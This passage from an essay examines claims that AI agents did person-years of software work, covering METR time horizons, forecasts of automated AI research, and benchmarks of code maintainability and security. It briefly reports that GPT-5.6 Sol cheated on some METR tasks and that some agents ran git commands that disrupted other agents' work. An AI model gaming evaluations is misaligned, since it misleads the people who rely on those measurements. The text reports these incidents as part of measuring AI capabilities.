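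It is also unclear why SWB was so much more useful than FastRender for so much less money. Claude Opus 5.5, the main model behind SWB, is much newer than the GPT-5.2 models that Cursor used. Rašić also set a narrower goal, a list of websites that had to work, while Lin's first instructions led agents deep into rarely used parts of the web standards.

### Dividing the work among agents

The two browsers also differ in how many agents built them. Lin at first let agents choose their own tasks through a shared file, much as Carlini did. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided hard tasks. Lin then divided the agents into planners, which split up the project, and workers, which each carried out one task. About 2,000 agents ran at once under this system.

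Rašić, by contrast, told Claude to finish one feature before starting the next. In SWB's first days, agents working on different features had edited the same files and spent much of their time resolving the conflicts. The project has gone smoothly since the change. Claude still passes simple jobs to cheaper models.

Bun's agents also ran into trouble minutes after they started on the full set of files, when some ran git commands that disturbed the others' unsaved work. After Sumner banned those commands and spread the agents over four copies of the code, 64 of them could work together, because the original program was already divided into files that they could translate separately. Carlini's agents did well for a similar reason while they had hundreds of separate tests to repair, but they got stuck on the one large job.

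Using many agents therefore seems to help when the work already comes in separate pieces. None of these projects shows whether a team of agents does better than a single agent with the same budget, because nobody built the same system both ways.

### Human input, cost and use

| Project | Human input | Existing tests or code | Cost of model use | Person-years, and who estimated them | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
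| C compiler | Tests, feedback and some design choices; hours not stated | Compiler test suites; GCC for comparison and some steps | Just under $20,000 | None stated | No, a research experiment |
| FastRender | Instructions, revised between runs | Web standards; borrowed libraries | Perhaps several million dollars | 110 (Software Improvement Group) | No, and never meant to be |
| Greenblatt's two projects | 1 to 2 hours of written guidance, then reminders | Not stated | Not stated | 3 to 30 for each whole project, of which 0.25 to 1 done (Greenblatt) | Not stated |
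| Bun in Rust | 3 hours of planning, then checking for most of 11 days | The complete original and its tests | About $165,000 | 3 (Sumner) | Yes, in Claude Code |
| SWB | A list of websites, ground rules and one decision about how agents work | Chromium for comparison; general libraries | $7,000 to $10,000 at list prices | None stated | Yes, by Rašić, for reading |

Human input does not rise with the size of the system. Even without its tests, SWB has four times as much code as the C compiler, but Rašić contributed far less technical work than Carlini. Newer models probably explain part of the difference. Another reason is that Claude could find out by itself what Chromium does with any page, while Carlini had to build the test program that made GCC useful for the kernel.

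All four named projects could be checked against something outside the agents' own code, whether an established program, a set of tests or a published standard. A company with an idea for a new kind of product starts with none of these, so someone would have to decide what counts as correct. Bun is the only one of the four that many people depend on, and it also had the most thorough tests and a builder who already knew the program.

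## What it means to say an AI did years of work

Sumner's estimate that Claude did three person-years of work on Bun is the sum of the hours engineers would have needed. Other such estimates have weaker support. According to Zvi's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #196*), Eli Tyre built software in two months with a Claude subscription and 70 hours of screen time, then asked Claude Fable how long people would once have needed to build it. The model estimated at least 7,000 hours, or 3.5 person-years.

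That total could describe one huge system or a hundred small tools of 70 hours each. Only the huge system would show that an AI can keep a large design consistent through years' worth of human work. The evaluation group METR avoids this ambiguity by measuring the length of a single task that an AI can complete, which it calls the time horizon. Much of the dispute over "years of work" is about whether a very large project is one long task or many short ones.

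### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is 4 hours, the square root of 2 × 8. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

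An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve has the form 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls. In this invented example, a curve with *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1 fits the results well:

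| Time a person needs | Share of attempts that succeed | Value of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 79% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 51% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 19% | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 6% |

The agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, an 80% horizon of 1 hour, and a 90% horizon of 27 minutes. Real results can show a similar gap. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is about 16 hours at 50%, while Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar for software that people have to rely on. METR also publishes 80% horizons and finds that they grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizons. It does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

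A model may always succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. This differs from the time an AI can run unattended, because agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. An agent that takes one night to rebuild a program that would take a person a month has done a month-long task. For the same reason, the MirrorCode agent that worked for 19 days did not demonstrate a 19-day horizon.

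### A horizon of about a week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon has grown from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

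METR has had trouble keeping up with this growth. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best models were failing fewer and fewer of its tasks. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took 8 hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

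Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a fuller title that adds "and are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimates are hard to avoid at this scale because timing three engineers on a one-year task would cost $900,000 at $150 an hour, and if the present trend continued, the AI's time horizon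 would grow tenfold before they finished.

Two outside analyses help show which parts of the measurement to trust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

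METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that METR's 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than its 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

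### The same models on everyday work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade them. Work inside a company is usually messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete research tasks at the company without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

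A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October figures, crosses 50% success at a task length of a little over two hours. The March figures give about 50 minutes, so the horizon on this work doubled about every five months. These estimates are rough because each uses only two points, but they suggest a horizon nearly 20 times shorter than METR's and somewhat slower growth.

Part of the gap arises because the two sources compare AI with different people. METR times newcomers, who have to learn their way around a task, while OpenAI's estimates concern its own researchers' work. Naam reports that familiarity could make as much as a tenfold difference. At 80% reliability, Naam finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, so familiarity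 can explain only part of the gap.

Success rates also vary by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models.

### Tasks that are easy and cheap to check

Horizons may be much longer on unusually tidy work, even if they are shorter on messy work. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers software tasks that an AI can easily and cheaply check for itself and that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. He had previously expected the 50% horizon on such tasks to be four times as long as on METR's, but now estimates that it is about 20 times as long and thinks well over 100 times is plausible.

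Greenblatt estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, public models had a horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. This assumes a good scaffold and an AI budget roughly equal to the cost of paying people to do the work. He based the estimate partly on his own trials on two very large projects and on Carlini's C compiler.

Error correction explains this, because the agent can keep testing its program with tests it wrote itself and repairing what fails. Several agents can write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding does not affect every test, and they can improve the tests as they work. If an agent building the tennis club's application breaks the rule against double bookings, a test fails and the agent can fix the mistake within minutes. Without the test, it might spend weeks adding features on top of the mistake.

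A calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly this affects long tasks. It assumes that the agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps:

| Share of mistakes the agent finds and repairs | Chance that none remain after 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In the bottom row, a task ten times as long is only slightly riskier. Greenblatt therefore expects each doubling of the horizon on these tasks to come faster than the one before. But mistakes that no test detects stay in the program, however many times the agent repairs it.

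Easy checking also helps AI companies train models, because they can reward correct answers. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. Greenblatt thinks that checking during the work matters more than checking during training. He sees performance drop from tasks the AI can check itself to tasks that only its trainers can check, and then drop much less from those to tasks that nobody can check easily.

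Some software fits Greenblatt's description poorly. He says that systems in which several computers act at once, and programs that depend on difficult algorithms, are harder to build through small repairs. METR's November tests include work that is even harder to check. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. METR rates models from a year ago as clearly inadequate at this kind of work and newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as borderline.

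### Years at 50%, days at 90%

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. That gap is unusually large. For the invented agent with the 4-hour horizon, the 90% horizon is a ninth of the 50% horizon. At that ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of two person-years would have a 90% horizon of about 11 weeks.

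For the 90% horizon to be a week or less, the curve would have to be much flatter, with task length only weakly predicting whether the AI would succeed. The AI would fail at some tasks that take people a few days and complete some that take them years. Greenblatt says that success depends mostly on which task the AI gets, not on luck within a task. A company could not safely conclude from a horizon of "years" that the AI would finish a two-year project of the company's, or even a two-week one.

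With less than a month of 2026 left, there is little evidence on this forecast. Testing it would mean seeing whether an AI can complete about half of a varied set of easily checked projects, each requiring years of human work. Even SWE-Marathon's longest tasks require only about a fifth of a person-year.

METR's results allow a rough check of the forecast. Twenty times a 40-hour week is 800 hours, or 0.4 person-years, which falls short. A hundred times is 4,000 hours, or two person-years, which would be enough. The AI would need a horizon at least 50 times METR's to reach one person-year. But Greenblatt's factor of 20 referred to METR's old tasks, and the new suite is different, so this comparison cannot establish whether the AI would meet the forecast.

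The best single case is Bun, which Sumner estimated at three person-years of work. Claude had a complete program to translate, thorough tests and Sumner's supervision. One success under those conditions makes a horizon of "years" believable for translating and copying software, but it is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed. The case for "decades" is much weaker, because the only estimate on that scale, 110 person-years for FastRender, is based on lines of code in a browser that was far from finished.

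A forecast about METR's ordinary tasks is easier to score. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, already considered this much too low. The reported result is about a working week, which is close to 40 hours. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but progress was clearly near the fast end of what Cotra had expected in January.

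### Could a relay of people do the same work?

One commenter on Greenblatt's post accepted that AI had completed very large tasks but questioned whether the horizon was really so long. The commenter proposed a test in which an unlimited supply of people work on a project, each for a fixed time before leaving for good. The project's horizon is the shortest stay that would still let them finish it. If people who stay three days each can build a program in relay, its horizon is three days, even if their combined work comes to several person-years.

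The argument is strongest when the task is to copy a program that comes with tests. A newcomer can pick one failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write the missing code, and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. None of this requires knowing the project's history. The commenter expected such a team to make many mistakes in behavior the tests did not cover and to leave code that was hard to maintain, and saw roughly the same pattern in AI-built copies.

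Searching a program for security faults can also be divided among people, because they can look in different places. METR makes a related distinction when it defines a task. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

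Greenblatt agreed that the horizon might well be only a few days by the relay definition. But he had in mind an AI that costs between 1% and 100% of what people would charge for the task, so he argued that a fair comparison would also limit the relay's labour. He suggested a cap of about 100 times the hours the task would normally take.

He also argued that a one-week horizon would matter much more on the relay definition than in METR's sense, because an AI that could match a relay of people who each stay a week might speed up AI research a lot. AI agents may even be better suited to relay work than people, since they read quickly and can absorb a complicated project as long as somebody has written down its state.

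The commenter agreed about the budget and thought that dividing the work might not slow people down much on these tasks. But the commenter came to a different conclusion about the AI. If AI does well because the work is easy to divide, it should do less well at learning on the job and on projects that are hard to divide, and people would have to stay closely involved for longer.

### A relay for gotree

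MirrorCode's gotree, which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost perfectly for $251, is one case for testing both arguments. It has more than 40 commands and 2,001 tests, most of them visible, so a newcomer would have plenty of work to do.

Epoch AI estimates that one engineer would need up to 17 weeks, or 85 working days, for gotree. If each person stays three days and spends the first one reading notes and code, the project needs 43 people and about 128 days of labour. That is 50% more than a single engineer would need, far below Greenblatt's cap of 100 times. The 50% is a guess, and the first few people would have to choose how the program stores its data before the others could divide up the commands. Even so, gotree looks like a task with a relay horizon of days.

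Greenblatt's point about budgets also holds, because the AI spent far less than the human work would have cost. At $150 an hour, the 2 to 17 weeks in Epoch AI's estimate would cost $12,000 to $102,000. The AI cost $251, about 0.2% to 2% of that.

Claude therefore replaced weeks of labour on gotree, though the job may never have required anyone to understand it for more than a few days at a time. The total labour saved matters to somebody deciding whether to pay for the work, but that shorter span is a better guide to whether the same AI could handle a project that does not come with a working original.

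A task can be easy to check and still be expensive for AI. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can check an entry by timing it, but after 82 improvements the easy ideas are gone. METR's very uncertain estimate is that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 when people do the work.

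Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which is the price of about 22 hours of human work. Beyond that amount, people were the better value. The contrast with gotree fits Greenblatt's condition that the task must need few new ideas. The relay argument predicts the same result, because a newcomer to the speedrun has no list of failing tests to work through and would probably repeat ideas that others had tried.

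### Dividing a project is part of the work

Steve Newman, a programmer who writes about AI, argues that an AI able to do every task in a two-year project may still be unable to do the project, because somebody also has to decide what the tasks are, what order to do them in, and what to change when one turns out badly.

The tennis club's application took two person-years, or 4,000 hours, but nobody could have written a list of 4,000 one-hour jobs at the start. Whether to store bookings by court or by member, for instance, depends on which reports the club will want later. If the programmers choose badly, each job may still go well on its own while the application becomes slower and harder to change. To notice the problem, someone has to understand many of the finished jobs at once.

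Carlini's compiler shows how much the division of work can matter. The agents could do small jobs by themselves, but they managed to compile the Linux kernel only after Carlini found a way to split that one large job into small ones.

Newman's argument and the relay objection are both reasons not to read a large total as a long horizon. When a project is easy to divide, the total overstates how hard the work was, which is the relay objection. Newman's argument applies to projects that are hard to divide, where success on the pieces overstates what an AI could do with the whole. Interpreting a claim that an AI did five person-years of work therefore requires knowing who divided it up. In a MirrorCode run, the original program's commands and tests suggest most of the division. Claude made nearly all the technical decisions in SWB, Rašić's browser, so SWB is better evidence of an AI managing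 a large project. However, copying what Chromium displays also breaks down into many small, visible differences.

### Person-years in forecasts

Some forecasters estimate when AI will automate research by predicting when its horizon will reach a threshold. The AI Futures Project used this method for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. One milestone in the scenario is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The project's estimates of the horizon this AI would need ranged from 1.5 months to 10 years.

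In working hours, the thresholds are about 250 and 20,000, an 80-fold difference. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that difference delays the milestone by 23 months. The starting point matters just as much:

| Where the 50% horizon is now | Time until it reaches 1.5 months of work | Time until it reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, from OpenAI's own research tasks | 25 months | 48 months |
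| 40 hours, from METR's tasks | 10 months | 32 months |
| 800 hours, from Greenblatt's factor of 20 | Already passed | 17 months |

These dates range from the past to almost the end of 2030, even though every row assumes the same rate of progress. If the horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubles only every five months, the figures in the top row become 35 and 66 months. If Greenblatt is right that doublings get faster, the figures in the bottom row are too high. Requiring 80% or 90% reliability would make all the dates later.

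Which row matters depends on what AI researchers' work involves. Greenblatt thinks little of their current work is both easy to check and free of new ideas, since experiments are expensive and someone has to judge which ones are worth running. Even so, the results on large software tasks were one of the main reasons he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. The commenter who proposed the relay test said their overall forecast was not very different from Greenblatt's, and that even a more cautious extrapolation suggested two to four years until AI could outperform people on any project done entirely by computer.

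According to Naam, the forecast in the 2025 scenario was for horizons of months by now and more than a year by the end of 2027. METR's figure of about a week is well below that, but Greenblatt's estimate for easily checked tasks roughly matches it. Naam argues that the scenario overstates what AI can do on real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. An error that large would delay the forecast by about two years if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months. The delay would be longer if horizons are growing more slowly on real work, as Naam also argues.

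The AI Futures Project's latest update, in November 2026, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes the update as a reaction to METR's study of Anthropic, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. The project now thinks AI that can fully automate AI research will more likely than not arrive in 2027, while Zvi puts the chance somewhat below 50%. METR's study measured how fast AI was improving inside one company, and did not depend on how many person-years any single task was worth.

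## What passing the tests leaves unmeasured

Anyone who estimates that an AI did a person-year of work assumes that its software is as good as what people would have delivered. Hidden tests check only part of this. The tennis club's application could pass them even if it kept all its code in a single tangled file, took a minute to display a busy month, or showed members' phone numbers to strangers. Researchers have to measure these qualities separately, and they have measured some much more than others.

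### The shape of ProgramBench solutions

Yang and colleagues compared the code that agents wrote for ProgramBench with the original code. They used only the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, so that the two programs did roughly the same things. The median attempt had 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the original, and 3 files, compared with 15. Agents also wrote far fewer functions, and made them longer:

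| Model | Functions (original) | Functions (AI version) | Average lines per function (original) | Average lines per function (AI version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

The originals differ between rows because each model did well on different programs.

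Some of the difference has causes other than design. An attempt that fails a quarter of the tests may lack some of the original's features. Agents often chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C or Rust, and the originals may contain code to support operating systems that the benchmark never uses. But these causes can hardly explain why GPT-5.4 wrote nine functions where people had written 88.

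Programmers divide code into files and functions so that they can change one part without reading the rest. If the booking application is one long file, someone adding a fifth court has to find every line that depends on there being four.

### Whether structure matters to an AI maintainer

An AI can read a thousand lines in seconds, so it may not need the divisions in code that help people. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested this in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* with six pairs of codebases. The two versions in each pair behaved the same and had the same architecture, but one was much messier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version.

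The AI succeeded equally often on the cleaner and the messier code. On the cleaner code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality, so the company had no commercial reason to want the result on success rates. Both versions of the code had the same architecture, so the experiment does not show what happens when an AI inherits code in three files instead of fifteen. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) found that AI tools did better at writing tests for well-kept code, but noted that larger models might handle poor code better.

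Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a problem that messiness does not explain. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks, deleted the bodies of some functions in each codebase, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed all the tests of existing behaviour. An agent then attempted each original benchmark task twice, once on the human code and once on the agent's code.

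Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Changes in how the inherited code handled errors and bad input predicted the failures, but its complexity and length did not. For example, a human-written function may report an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version returns an empty value and lets the program continue. Among tasks where the agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, the odds that it was the human-written one were 1.83 times as high when the agent-written version had such a change. Most of the gap remains unexplained, and the models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are now old.

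Small differences in behaviour therefore seem to hinder an AI maintainer more than untidy code does. But people make almost nine in ten of the later commits that modify agents' code, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), so it still matters whether people can read it.

### Changes that maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers can judge qualities that its tests do not cover. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 reports an early study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own, while three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need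 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

METR thought it somewhat unlikely that such standards would matter less once AI did the work, because they are generally useful as projects grow. The study followed an earlier trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that newer models probably speed them up, although the trial's method has become unreliable.

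In March 2026 METR published a larger study. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 of the original human changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The projects had accepted all of the human changes years before, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their automated test scores. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, but others did not fix the reported fault or broke other code, so the tests had missed real errors.

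METR warns against treating this result as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a programmer would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might also solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human changes averaged only about 17 lines, so the study is weak evidence about whole programs.

The gap persists in newer models, at least when language models judge code quality. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behaviour tests on 62.1% of tasks, but only 34.7% once the grade included code quality. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also reached 34.7% (33 of 95 tasks), but the three models shared only 13 successes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the quality. Earlier checks found that the benchmark's model judges agreed well with human experts,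 though the models' judgments may still differ from those of a project's own maintainers.

### SlopCodeBench and the cost of early decisions

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how easy code is to change, which a reviewer can only predict, by making an agent extend its own program. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives new requirements and its earlier code, but no record of its earlier reasoning, and it never sees the tests.

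In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python. Four later stages add, in order, JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic repairs, and three more languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the tool must rewrite much of it to support other languages, while one that kept those rules separate can add a language in one place.

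A stage counts as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that stage and for every earlier one. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the public leaderboard, listed these results in November 2026:

| Model and reasoning effort | Passes all tests so far | Passes all tests of the new stage | Passes the new stage's core tests | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
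| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 |

Orlanski and colleagues measure erosion as the share of a program's complexity that is in overly complicated functions, meaning those with more than ten independent paths through them. The number of paths increases with each decision point in the function. A function's complexity is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a complexity of 20 × 10 = 200. Ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have a complexity of 20 apiece, or 200 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

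In the original experiments, erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of 473 human projects, whose average erosion was 0.34. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages by repeatedly adding near-identical branches. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last.

It is less clear that erosion causes the failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid typical bad habits, the erosion in its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Cleaner code may help only in projects with more than eight stages.

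The low scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 stages, only three more than the much older GPT-5.5, while scores on Vibe Code Bench rose steeply over a similar period. One mistake can make an agent fail every later stage, and agents have to infer some edge cases that the requirements don't state. Orlanski and colleagues checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but scores barely change from model to model, as on NL2Repo-Bench, where faulty tasks were the likely cause.

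*SWE-Milestone* (2026) separates the effect of accumulated mistakes from the difficulty of the tasks. Agents attempt the same series of changes both by building on their own earlier work and by starting each change from the project's official code. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates in this benchmark fell from 80% to 38% when agents' changes were chained.

### AI-written code after people accept it

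Studies of real projects have found less severe problems. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 accepted changes for 90 days and found that no agent's code needed measurably more follow-up work per line than human code in the same projects. Maintainers reversed changes by the agent Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) also found that agents' code needed about as much maintenance overall as human code, but it needed 45% more bug fixing.

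These results depend heavily on the project and on the method. In one project that *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* examined, programmers later modified 17% of the lines that an AI wrote under human supervision and 93% of the human lines. In another, they modified 73% of the AI's lines and 1% of the human lines. All these studies follow code that a reviewer had already accepted, so they cannot show how well a program would last if an AI designed all of it and nobody reviewed it.

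### Speed and memory

A program can pass tests on small inputs and still be too slow on large ones. Suppose a tool finds duplicate lines by comparing every line with every other. A file of 1,000 lines needs about 500,000 comparisons, which take 5 milliseconds at 100 million comparisons a second. A file of a million lines needs about 500 billion, which take almost an hour and a half.

*PerfAgent* (2026) describes how two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, measure speed. An agent has to make existing code faster without breaking it, and its score is its speedup divided by a human expert's. If the expert makes a program four times as fast and the agent makes it three times as fast, the score is 0.75. A benchmark like ProgramBench could instead compare the agent's program with the original by running both on the same large inputs and recording the time and peak memory.

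Yang and colleagues have not done this, and they warn that a copy could pass every test while being orders of magnitude slower than the original. The worry is realistic because the agents most often choose Python, which usually runs far more slowly than the originals' languages. Slow code also caused failures in ProjDevBench and was a weakness of Carlini's C compiler, but neither case gives a general estimate of how fast AI-built programs are.

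### Security

Some security tools search source code for patterns known to be dangerous, but *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out that they miss insecure code that matches none of those patterns. Graders can instead attack the running program, but they must also check that it works, because a program that does nothing resists every attack. BaxBench does this for the server side of web applications, and attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that had passed their functional tests.

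*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) contains 450 tasks made from 150 real vulnerabilities. Depending on the task, an agent fills in the functions where the vulnerability was, rewrites the whole files, or rebuilds a larger part of the project, typically about 2,500 lines. The specification never mentions security. Six models produced working code in 74% to 91% of tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1%.

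In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt the part of a Java program that imports YAML files. It used a standard loading function that lets the file specify which types of object to create, so a malicious file could exploit it. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe loader and passed both sets of tests.

Wu and colleagues took every task from a place where real software had contained a vulnerability, and they favoured difficult cases, so the 25.1% is not an estimate of how much AI-written code is secure in general. Human programmers working from the same specifications might also do badly.

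Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2% and hardly affected whether the code worked. Much of the problem is therefore that models do not apply what they know unless asked. The reminder helped least where security depends on a decision the specification leaves out, such as which data to keep private, and models almost never got these cases right. For the tennis club, someone has to decide whether members may see each other's phone numbers, and a model that reads only a list of functions may not notice that this needs deciding.

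Faults like these also reach the public. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly deployed applications it examined. It rated about two thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. Researchers would have to inspect small human-written applications in the same way to tell how much of this is due to AI.

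### Inputs that no test covers

Bun's Rust version and many of AppForge's Android applications passed their tests but still went wrong on other inputs. When an original program exists, researchers can estimate how often a copy goes wrong by running both on new inputs. If the copy fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* random inputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if researchers find no difference on 3,000 random inputs, they can be 95% confident that the copy fails on less than 0.1% of such inputs. That may be reliable enough for a tool that one biologist uses, but a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail on nearly a thousand of them.

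The calculation holds only if the new inputs resemble real use. An attacker looks for the rare inputs that a random sample would miss. For a new product, researchers have no original to compare it with, but they can look for crashes or check general rules, such as no court having two bookings for the same hour.

### Keeping software running

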